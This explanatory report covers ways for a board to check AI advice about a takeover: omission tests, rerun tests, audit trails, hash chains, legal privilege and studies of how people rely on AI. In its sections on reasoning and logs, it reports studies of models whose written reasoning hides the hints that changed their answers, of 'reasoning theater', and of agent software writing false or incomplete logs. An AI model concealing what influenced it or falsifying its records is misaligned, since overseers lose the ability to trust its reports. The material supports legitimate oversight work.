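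Dou and colleagues found a partial remedy that works with a hosted model. Software that read a case one chunk at a time, filling in the checklist as it went, captured on average 28 percentage points more of the experts' details than the best models' summaries did. The secretary could have the language model go through the pack 20 pages at a time and list every legal claim, debt, guarantee and condition, with a quotation and page number for each. The analyst could then compare this list with her own. Software can also list the pages that no citation points to. If pages 290 to 330 are on that list, she can check them first.

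Automatic detection of omissions is less mature. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source document, keep the summary the same, and measure the change in the probability a language model assigns to the summary, which should drop if the summary mentions the fact. In 80 pairs of summaries, the method distinguished summaries that omitted the fact from summaries that included it 76% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers allowed for edits that only reword the source, a simpler version of the method was right only 59% to 62% of the time. The method also needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which many hosted services don't provide. Somebody also has to name the fact before the test can check for it, and an analyst who already has the lawsuit on her list can search the summary for the word instead.

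### Asking for reasons and reading the reasoning

Asking the model why it recommended approval takes little effort and can be useful if directors treat the reply as a list of arguments. They can check whether the rival's margins are high and whether that makes €40 million a low price. The argument may be sound even if it played no part in producing the recommendation.

Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Because these steps come first, they can affect the answer, which makes them better evidence of its causes than an explanation written afterward. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful when the information in the request reaches the answer through the written steps, but a model can also take a shortcut straight from the request to the answer without the steps affecting it.

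To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, experimenters usually plant a hint. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to questions, such as a supposed expert's suggested answer. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their written reasoning did not mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tried six kinds of hint on newer models trained specifically to reason. According to Young (2026), when a hint changed the answer in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's paper, *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models that anyone can download.

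Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. An AI judge then read the reasoning and decided whether it acknowledged the hint. It did so in 69.7% of cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint mattered as well:

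| Hint given to the model | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

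The hints that models acknowledge least often are the ones a board is most likely to give by accident. A request that begins "Management strongly supports this purchase" is like the hint that gave a professor's opinion, and a chat in which the model has already praised the deal is like the hint that gave an earlier answer.

Directors would usually see even less than Young's judge did, because they read only the final answer, not the reasoning. Using a rough keyword search, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 12 models, the figures were 93% and zero.

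The percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. Classifying the same cases differently raised his overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are also very different from a takeover recommendation. Sun found that training a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness did not reliably improve it on others, so a supplier that advertises "faithful reasoning" should name its test. Even the best model in Young's experiment left out the hint about one time in ten, so a board still cannot assume that the reasoning is a complete account.

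A newer model's reasoning can be harder to monitor than an older model's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Companies want this kind of record. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, in which 76.1% rated audit trails of an AI agent's "logic and sources" critical or highly critical. The survey comes from Credo AI, which sells governance software. One practitioner valued such traces because "they show the reasoning steps the agent took to reach a decision." That is only partly right, because an entry made by ordinary software recording which files the system opened is a real log, but the reasoning stored beside it is more text from the model.

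Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile if directors use it only to find reasons to distrust the summary. Reasoning that includes "management wants this approved, so the summary should be positive" gives the board good grounds for distrust, but the absence of such statements is very weak evidence that the summary is sound.

### Changing one fact and running it again

A rerun test avoids relying on what the model writes about itself. The tester changes one thing in the input and sees whether the recommendation changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures whether a source influenced an answer by removing the source and running the question again. It scores this influence separately from whether the answer is correct and whether the citations match, because a model can succeed at one and fail at another.

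Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the analyst runs each version of the manufacturer's request 20 times, with these invented results:

| What the analyst changed | Runs that recommended approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 of 20 |
| Removed the €5 million lawsuit | 19 of 20 |
| Raised the lawsuit to €50 million | 18 of 20 |
| Moved the €5 million lawsuit from page 312 to page 1 | 9 of 20 |
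| Asked for "the case for and against the purchase" instead of "the case for the purchase" | 12 of 20 |

The lawsuit on page 312 had almost no effect on the recommendation, even when the claim was for €50 million against a company priced at €40 million. That is alarming, because any sensible adviser would react to such a claim. The model does react to a much smaller claim on page 1, so it seems to have overlooked the lawsuit because of where it was. The wording of the request also mattered. If it had made no difference, a gap as large as 19 against 12 would appear in only about one in 50 such tests. The drop from 19 to 18 could easily be chance.

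The board now knows that the recommendation is insensitive to a fact the directors consider important, but it still doesn't know whether buying the rival is a good idea. The nine approvals given when the lawsuit was on page 1 are no better a guide to that than the original 19. The directors should set the recommendation aside and discuss the lawsuit themselves.

The same method can test a stated reason. The summary gave high profit margins as its main reason, so the analyst lowers them to the industry average and runs the request again. If the model still recommends approval in 19 of 20 runs, the margins were not necessary to the recommendation. They may still have contributed, since the model could have had several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Sun describes a related test in which researchers insert a word into the input. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention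 that word. Other researchers have adapted this test for models whose internal probabilities they cannot see, so it can be used with a hosted model.

Editing the pack takes more care than running the model. If the analyst changes the lawsuit on page 312 but the accounts on page 140 still set aside money for a €5 million claim, the pack contradicts itself, and the contradiction may affect the model's output. She therefore has to change every mention. She should also work on clearly labelled copies, so that an imaginary €50 million lawsuit never reaches a director. The five versions need 100 runs in total, each of about 240,000 tokens. At €5 per million tokens, those 24 million tokens would cost €120.

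Nobody can test every fact, so the analyst should start with the wording of the request, the main reason the summary gives, and the missing facts that bear on the price.

### Looking inside the model

A language model calculates millions of intermediate numbers, called internal representations, between receiving a request and producing a token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and which of them affect the output. Their work comes closest to what a director might imagine as a full explanation.

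In their citation study, for example, van Dort and Heuss asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, simple questions such as what the capital of Uganda is. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied selected internal numbers from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation. If copying a number makes the citation appear or disappear, that part of the calculation helps determine whether the model adds one.

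The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. Its internal representation of its answer was not among the most decisive factors. So a citation to a page about the rival may show little more than that the page mentions the rival.

The researchers could also adjust this behaviour. Weakening the parts they had identified removed nine of 13 false citations in one test. But on 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, strengthening those parts raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

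Other researchers have looked inside models for signs that the written reasoning is for show. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes work on "Reasoning Theater", in which models had internally settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning steps, and someone reading only those steps could not have told.

The manufacturer can't run any of these tests on a hosted model, because they require access to the internal numbers. It could download an open model and hire specialists, but they would be applying methods developed on one-sentence questions to a 400-page pack. Sun also warns that a match between an explanation and selected internal signals may capture only part of the calculation. As of 2026, a board can learn about general weaknesses from this research, such as citations that follow names, and the research may help suppliers build better systems, but it can't explain why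 the model recommended this purchase. If a supplier claims that its product can, the board should ask the supplier to predict which of the analyst's changes will alter the recommendation, and then run the changes to check.

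## Recording AI advice so that it can be checked later

The analyst could test the recommendation because she had the exact request, all 400 pages and the same version of the model. An investigator who arrives two years after the purchase will have only what the company kept, because nobody will remember the exact wording of the request. The company therefore has to decide before the meeting what to record.

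### The purchase, event by event

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording each step in a system's life as an event. Each event has a time, a named person or system, and identifiers that link it to the model, data and documents involved. The paper is mainly for organisations that adapt and deploy models, such as a bank with a mortgage chatbot, and its list of what to record is longer than a board needs.

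The table keeps only what the manufacturer needs for the summary. Several fields use a fingerprint, or hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, its fingerprint changes.

| Event | What to record | Invented entry for the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Name, version, owner and fingerprint of each file | Board pack, version 3, with the legal report, version 2 |
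| Question | Exact wording, with any standing instructions in the software | "Summarise the case for the purchase" |
| System and model | Product, supplier and dated model version | The supplier's identifier for the version, copied in full |
| Settings | Randomness, length limit and permitted tools | Randomness at the supplier's default, web search off |
| Retrieved passages | The pages the model actually received | All 400 pages |
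| Output | Full text of every run, including discarded ones | One summary recommending approval |
| Human edits | Text before and after, editor and time | The secretary corrected the year of a supply contract |
| Approval | Approver, time and fingerprint of the approved text | The finance director, 10:02 on Monday |
| What directors saw | Version sent to each director, and time opened | Version 2, sent to all directors on Monday afternoon |
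| What directors asked | Question, answer and who gave it | "Does the price allow for the lawsuit?" |
| Decision | Outcome, reasons, and whether it followed the advice | Approved, refused or postponed |

The record of the 68% estimate needs the same fields, with the training data, code and assumptions in place of the board pack. It also needs the comparison group and data preparation used for the attribution.

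Ojewale and colleagues want approvals recorded with the same care as technical events, because many organisations leave them scattered through email threads. They also want a record of waivers, which are decisions to skip a normal check. For example, if the papers arrive late and the chair lets the summary go out before a second reader checks it, the record should include the chair's name and the reason.

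An approval has to refer to an exact text. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI system sends. A user clicks "confirm" in the chat window, and the system emails a document to a press address. The server that issues permissions has none for that recipient and attachment, so the click shows only that somebody's account confirmed something. The manufacturer could have the same problem if the finance director approved the summary at 10:02 and a manager softened a sentence at 10:10. An entry that reads "summary approved" would fit both versions unless it also included the fingerprint of the 10:02 text, which would reveal the change.

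Even a complete audit trail gives only the order of events. Ojewale and colleagues accept that it cannot establish whether one event caused another. If the directors received the summary on Monday and approved the purchase on Friday, an investigator still has to ask them whether they did so because of the summary.

### Tracing a statement back to its source

Provenance is the recorded origin of a statement, and a company can describe it in a standard vocabulary called PROV. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published the core of PROV in *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013). Its three basic types are entities, which are things such as documents; activities, which happen over time; and agents, which are people, organisations or pieces of software with some responsibility for what happened. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents,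 defines an entity as a thing "with fixed aspects", so each version of the summary is a separate entity.

Named relations link these types. For the purchase, the record might contain:

| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, version 2 | wasDerivedFrom | Summary, version 1 |
| Summary, version 1 | wasGeneratedBy | Summarising run |
| Summarising run | used | Board pack, version 3 |
| Summarising run | wasAssociatedWith | Language model |
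| Language model | actedOnBehalfOf | Company secretary |

An investigator can follow the links backwards from the summary to the pack, and then to the spreadsheet behind a figure in the pack. If the finance team finds an error in the spreadsheet, it can follow the links forwards to list every paper that used the wrong figure. The last row helps with accountability because it names the person responsible for the software.

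PROV standardises the form of the record so that two companies' systems can exchange it, but it doesn't prevent people from entering false links. Linking each sentence to a passage takes much more work than linking whole files, so the manufacturer could reserve sentence-level links for claims about price, debts, legal risks and conditions.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

If a manager later adds the missing lawsuit to the stored summary, a hash chain makes the change detectable. Each new entry stores a fingerprint calculated from the entry itself and from the fingerprint before it:

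h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)

Here, record n is the new entry, h(n−1) is the previous fingerprint, and H is the function that produces fingerprints. The demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues starts the chain from a fixed word and uses SHA-256, a standard function whose result is usually written as 64 letters and digits.

A much simpler function shows how this works. Each record is represented by a number, and the fingerprint starts at zero. For each record, the function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the record's number and keeps the last two digits. The last column shows the fingerprints after the manager rewrites entry 2, which changes its number from 40 to 41.

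| Entry | Record's number | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Board pack filed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Summary stored | 40 | 76 | 77 |
| 3. Secretary's correction | 68 | 96 | 99 |
| 4. Summary sent to directors | 5 | 93 | 02 |

If the manager changes only the summary, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 77 at entry 2 but finds 76 in the file. If he also recalculates the later fingerprints, the chain is consistent again but ends in 02 instead of 93. Only someone who kept a copy of the original 93 can then detect the change.

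With this simple function he could also cheat by changing entry 3 from 68 to 65, which brings the chain back to 93. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

The protection therefore depends on a copy of the latest fingerprint that the company cannot alter. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, suggests using storage that blocks overwriting or a transparency log, a record that people can only add to. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when an operator keeps its own logs, outsiders still have to trust the operator. The manufacturer's secretary could email the fingerprint to the outside auditors after every meeting without revealing anything about the deal.

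The outside copy also makes it possible to detect deletions from the end of the chain. If the company held the only copy, somebody could delete entry 4, and the other three would still form a valid chain ending in 96. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the deletion, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it confirms that nobody altered or truncated the log.

### A sealed record can still be false or incomplete

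A hash chain can detect changes made to a log entry after it is written, but not an entry that was false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as search or email. The software that runs an agent usually also writes its log. The researchers made one such program, the coding assistant aider, keep a false log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

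Logs can also lose content without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts one action at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected them and saved neither the request nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, 19 logs had this or a similar gap. Dai and colleagues noticed only because they separately recorded the traffic between the program and the model.

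Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against that separate record. The researchers changed one detail in each of 115 logs and gave the original and altered versions to 20 people, with three people reading each version. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing logs with the separate record caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. These rates come from programming tasks and probably do not carry over to board papers.

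The need for a second record does apply here. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that nobody can confirm a claim such as "every action followed the policy" from records that only the audited party writes. If that party leaves out a violation, its records look the same as if the violation had never happened.

Other records of the model's use already exist outside the board's own log. The language model's supplier counts requests, the board portal records what each director opened, and the mail system records which emails left the company. Suppose the manufacturer's log contains one request to summarise the pack, but the supplier's account shows six that afternoon. Staff may have been testing the software, or somebody may have discarded five cautious summaries and kept the sixth. When the analyst moved the lawsuit to page 1, the model recommended approval in only 9 of 20 runs. At that rate,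 six attempts would produce at least one recommendation to approve about 97% of the time.

Zhao also asks companies to make claims about AI that somebody can check. The company should specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our use of AI in board papers is fully controlled" meets none of these requirements. The manufacturer could instead claim that in 2026, under version 2 of its AI policy, a named person approved the exact text of every document before the portal sent it to directors. The claim covers every document because nobody can reliably tell from a file whether AI wrote it.

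An auditor would compare the portal's list of documents with the approvals. If the approval records are complete, one document without an approval would disprove the claim. Confirming it would require a matching approval for every document. If the company had lost June's approvals, the auditor would give the verdict "undecidable" and report the missing records separately. Zhao illustrates the method with invented records and has not tested it.

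### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An investigator with a perfect record of the request may still fail to reproduce the summary. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same request should always give the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why hosted models often give different answers even at this setting.

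Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A supplier's server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers, which slightly changes the probabilities of the next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher, and all the text that follows may then differ.

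The company sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the answers, all 1,000 were the same. In a separate test, an improved version of the rewritten software was slower than the standard software, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work. A customer of a hosted model can ask for this kind of software but usually can't install it.

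The differences can affect accuracy as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of processors and the batch size.

Over two years, changes to the model are likely to matter more than rounding. Ojewale and colleagues note that suppliers may patch or retrain a model after a customer has deployed it. Once a supplier retires the old version, nobody outside the supplier can rerun the request on it.

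The company should therefore store the complete input and output, so that anyone can check what the directors received without rerunning the model. It should also do any reruns while the same model is still available. The analyst's 20 runs of the unchanged request, 19 of which recommended approval, are better evidence of how stable the advice was than any later run on a newer model. For the 68% estimate, the finance team should keep the model file, the data, the code and the versions of the supporting software. If the company ran an open language model on its own computers, it could keep a copy of that model too.

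Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm* (2026), an opinion piece by a former deputy chief auditor at IBM, argues that audits assume people can retrace a decision and that AI often makes this impossible. Auditors would then have to ask whether an output falls within an acceptable range. The argument about retracing is fair for a language model's internal calculation, but an auditor can still retrace the events around it.

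### Agents that take many steps

A boardroom agent may search the company's files, look up news about a rival, run a spreadsheet and consult another agent before it writes anything. A log with only the request and the final answer omits these steps. For each step, the log should record the tool the agent used, the exact instruction it gave and the result. It should also record any step the software refused.

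The record should also list what the agent had permission to open. Elsayed and Jones found that specialists in AI governance worry about agents that inherit the access rights of whoever created them. A person with access to patients' health records can build an agent, share it, and expose the records to colleagues who have no right to see them. At the manufacturer, a manager who uses the company secretary's agent might get answers that draw on the board's confidential discussion of his dismissal. A list of permissions shows only that this could happen. As Zhao points out, an auditor needs the log of the run to learn what the agent did.

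If the company also stores the agent's written reasoning, it should label it as text from the model, not as part of the log.

### Private chatbots and the Heppner ruling

Company logs do not record a director using a personal phone to photograph a page of the board papers and ask a public chatbot about it. In Deloitte's survey, only 6% of 67 public companies monitored company devices or accounts to manage the risk of unapproved AI tools, and such monitoring would not cover personal phones. The board can offer an approved tool and ask directors to declare any other AI tools they used for each decision. Because a declaration depends on the director's honesty and memory, the audit trail should present it as the director's own account.

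The conversation may still exist on the director's phone or the supplier's computers, where a court can obtain it. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was under investigation for defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a subpoena, he used the public version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on his possible defence. Federal agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

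Heppner's lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine kept the documents from the prosecution. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected both arguments in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*.

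Rakoff found that the chats lacked at least two of the three elements of privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, and the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, use them for training and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of getting legal advice, was less clear-cut. Heppner meant to discuss the reports with his lawyers, but they had not told him to use Claude, and sending the lawyers the results afterwards could not make the chats privileged. The work-product argument failed mainly because Heppner had acted on his own.

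The ruling leaves some room for protected use. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional who helps a lawyer and whose work can be privileged. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) criticises commentary that treats any use of AI as an automatic loss of privilege, because the court applied ordinary rules that do not depend on the technology. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* adds that courts may treat company tools with confidentiality guarantees differently, and lists Warner v. Gilbarco as protecting work product made with AI. Heppner is one trial judge's decision in a criminal case, and Rakoff disagreed with an earlier ruling from the same district on whether work product must be prepared at a lawyer's direction to be protected.

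Most advice to a board about whether to buy a company is commercial, so it isn't privileged, whether or not AI is involved. The manufacturer's risk concerns its lawyers' private assessment of the €5 million lawsuit. Rakoff held that if Heppner put privileged information into Claude, he waived the privilege by sharing it. If a director pasted the lawyers' assessment into a public chatbot, the customer suing the rival could argue that the manufacturer had also lost its privilege. The manufacturer could answer that the privilege belongs to the company and that one director had no authority to waive it, a question that did not arise for Heppner.

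### What shareholders and opponents can obtain

A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing often asks for company records before deciding whether to sue. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed this right by amending section 220 of its General Corporation Law. The section now contains a defined list of records, which includes board minutes and the materials a board received in connection with its actions, as well as basic documents such as the charter and recent accounts. The shareholder must describe the purpose of the request and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

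If the manufacturer were a Delaware company, the AI summary in its pack would be on the list, but the wording of the request, the discarded outputs and a director's private chats normally would not. A court can order further specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential. But if a company lacks formal records such as minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might mean emails and could conceivably mean chats. Keeping proper minutes therefore gives shareholders less reason to look at informal messages.

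The 2025 limits apply to inspection, but once a lawsuit is under way, each side can usually demand a much wider range of relevant documents. Sharry and colleagues advise Australian boards to treat AI chats, recordings and transcripts like emails, which courts and regulators may be able to obtain.

Companies have a reason to keep fewer records, because an opposing lawyer can read a draft aloud in court even if somebody corrected its mistake an hour later. AI also creates records that companies did not have before, such as word-for-word transcripts of meetings. Directors who know that the software stores every question may stop asking naive but useful ones, such as "where does the 68% come from?" They might also move their questions to private chatbots, and the extra recording would then leave the company with less evidence.

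But a director who acted carefully needs evidence of it, as the German burden of proof and the Star judge's reliance on documents illustrate. If she asked whether the price allowed for the lawsuit, a note made at the time could help her more than anything she says from memory six years later.

The same record can also hurt a director. The portal might show that another director had the summary open for four minutes and never opened the pack, or that he learned about the lawsuit from the approved AI tool and voted without mentioning it. He would then prefer that the company had kept no record. But a company cannot fairly keep only the helpful entries, and a court that discovered it had done so would probably distrust the rest.

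### Retention rules

A retention rule sets what the company keeps, for how long, and what it deletes. The main options serve the two aims unequally:

| Rule | What it does for a careful director | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Preserves all the evidence | Opponents can search every draft and careless remark, and directors may turn to private tools |
| Keep only the final pack and minutes | Helps if the minutes record her questions | Nobody can establish how the AI advice arose |
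| Keep the audit trail and delete working material on a schedule | Preserves the advice, the checks and her questions | Staff must sort documents correctly and stop deletion in time |

The third rule suits the manufacturer best. Under it, the company would keep the fields in the event table and delete meeting transcripts, draft minutes and minor edits once the board has approved the minutes. For a decision of this size, it should also keep the discarded outputs, even though they look like drafts, because without them nobody can tell whether somebody chose the most favourable of six summaries.

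A company should keep records of AI advice for as long as somebody can sue over the board's decision. In Germany, a company's claims against its management board members expire after ten years if the company was listed at the time of the breach and after five years otherwise. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, has six years to seek a penalty against a director.

The company must stop deleting records as soon as it expects a lawsuit or investigation. Sharry and colleagues warn against retention policies that accidentally destroy documents after they become subject to disclosure. Routine deletion under a rule adopted years earlier is easy to defend, but deleting records in the week after the purchase fails looks like concealment.

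A company can delete a document without breaking the hash chain. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the chain covers a fingerprint of each document, and the system stores the encrypted text separately. When the retention period ends, the system erases the text, keeps the entry and adds a new entry that records the erasure. The company can then prove that a draft existed on a certain date and that it deleted the draft on schedule. It can remove personal data in the same way. If the erased text was very short, such as "approve" or "reject", anyone could identify it by calculating the fingerprint of each word and seeing which one matches. The system can prevent this by adding a random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, then erasing that number with the text.

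A director's questions to an approved AI tool are the hardest material to classify. The company could treat them like handwritten notes and delete them once the board has approved the minutes, which would leave directors free to ask naive questions. A director who wants an important question on record can repeat it at the meeting. The minutes might then read: "A director asked whether the price allowed for the €5 million lawsuit on page 312. The finance director replied that it did not." The company can keep that record for ten years without keeping a transcript of everything else.

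## What experiments show about explanations and trust

A good audit trail lets an investigator see exactly which explanations the manufacturer's directors received, but not whether those explanations helped them judge the advice or only made them more willing to accept it. In experiments on this question, researchers typically give participants a series of small decisions and advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. They show explanations to only some participants and count how often each group follows the advice.

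### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, which involves a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which concerns whether people act on that party's advice. People can have either without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe somebody who doesn't trust a bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Conversely, a director could trust the finance team's model in general but reject the 68% because she knows the rival's largest customer is leaving.

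The difference matters because a company can easily ask its directors how much they trust a system, but may learn little from the answer about what they do with its advice. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations changed how often people followed the AI, but average trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same with explanations (4.40) as without them (4.45). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, likewise concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Even if all the manufacturer's directors reported high trust in the summary, the board would not know whether any of them would notice the missing lawsuit.

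People may also rely on advice because they like its conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less carefully. A director who already wants to buy the rival could therefore accept the summary with little scrutiny, even if they don't particularly trust AI.

### Measuring reliance with two rates

A director who accepts every correct recommendation may be a good judge of advice, or she may accept everything. To tell these apart, Schemmer and colleagues have each participant decide alone, then show the AI's advice, then let the participant decide again. They calculate two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Simpler names are the switching rate and the resistance rate:

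switching rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

resistance rate = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose one of the manufacturer's directors judges 40 past deals whose outcomes she doesn't know, with these invented results:

| Her first answer | AI advice | Deals | What she did next |
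|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Switched to the advice in 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Kept her own answer in 7 |
| Same as the AI's | Right or wrong | 20 | Neither rate counts these |

Her switching rate is 40% and her resistance rate is 70%. If she had accepted all the advice, the rates would have been 100% and 0%, and if she had ignored it all, they would have been 0% and 100%. Anyone can score perfectly on one rate without any judgement, so an experiment has to report both.

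Schemmer and colleagues leave out deals on which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgement. This is reasonable, but it means that neither rate counts a mistake that matters to boards, in which a director already wanted to approve a bad purchase and the AI recommended approval too. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments used an older definition, which would count this as overreliance because the director's final answer matched the AI's wrong one. Another 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and the remaining two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of overreliance for identical behaviour.

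Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The AI normally classified 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers chose a set on which it was right only half the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other group also saw the review's most influential words highlighted, which the researchers had identified using LIME.

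The switching rate was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them. The resistance rate was 71.9% without and 69.5% with, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance and did not simply make people follow the AI more often. The averages support this, but the experiment was too small to settle it, because the results are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in resistance to a 5-point rise. The practical benefit was modest. Participants with explanations judged 56.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 53.9% for those without, and guessing would give 50%.

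*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same two rates and found a clearer trade-off. When explanations included examples, the switching rate was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than with explanations that listed only the important features, but the resistance rate was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. These wide ranges leave the size of each effect uncertain, but explanations with examples seem to have made both good and bad advice more persuasive.

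### More right answers without better judgement

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But in the experiments that Bansal, Wu and colleagues reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), the AI alone did better than people who had seen its advice and explanations. In one test of spotting fake reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that made people copy the AI more often would therefore have improved their results, even an explanation that taught them nothing.

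A study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) shows the same pattern. Online workers estimated house prices with the help of statistical models. According to figures given by Bansal and colleagues, people alone were wrong by $331,000 on average, people with a model by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. The study also tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could instead make people less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the house. A director who carefully follows the finance team's sum of +13, +8 and −3 could similarly forget to ask whether anyone has checked the rival's customer list.

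Bansal and colleagues removed the AI's advantage by choosing tasks and examples on which it was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others saw both of these and an explanation.

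On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they scored 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. When explanations were added, they scored 88%. On the other two tasks, AI advice also helped and explanations added no significant improvement. Explanations written by people, which the researchers included in case the AI's own were too poor, did no better.

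On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to people.

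The researchers also tried an explanation that adapted to the AI's confidence. When its confidence was low, the screen also showed an argument for the other answer. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers didn't become significantly more accurate.

The AI systems in that study are now old, and people had to write the law school explanations because no automatic method could write reasonable ones. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-5.1, a much newer language model that can write fluent explanations. They showed 240 people with experience of buying used cars 16 car advertisements each and asked whether the price was reasonable or too high. They chose the advertisements so that the AI was right about 75% of them, judged against the opinions of three car experts. Some participants saw two extra AI assessments, one based only on the photographs and one based only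 on the car's specifications.

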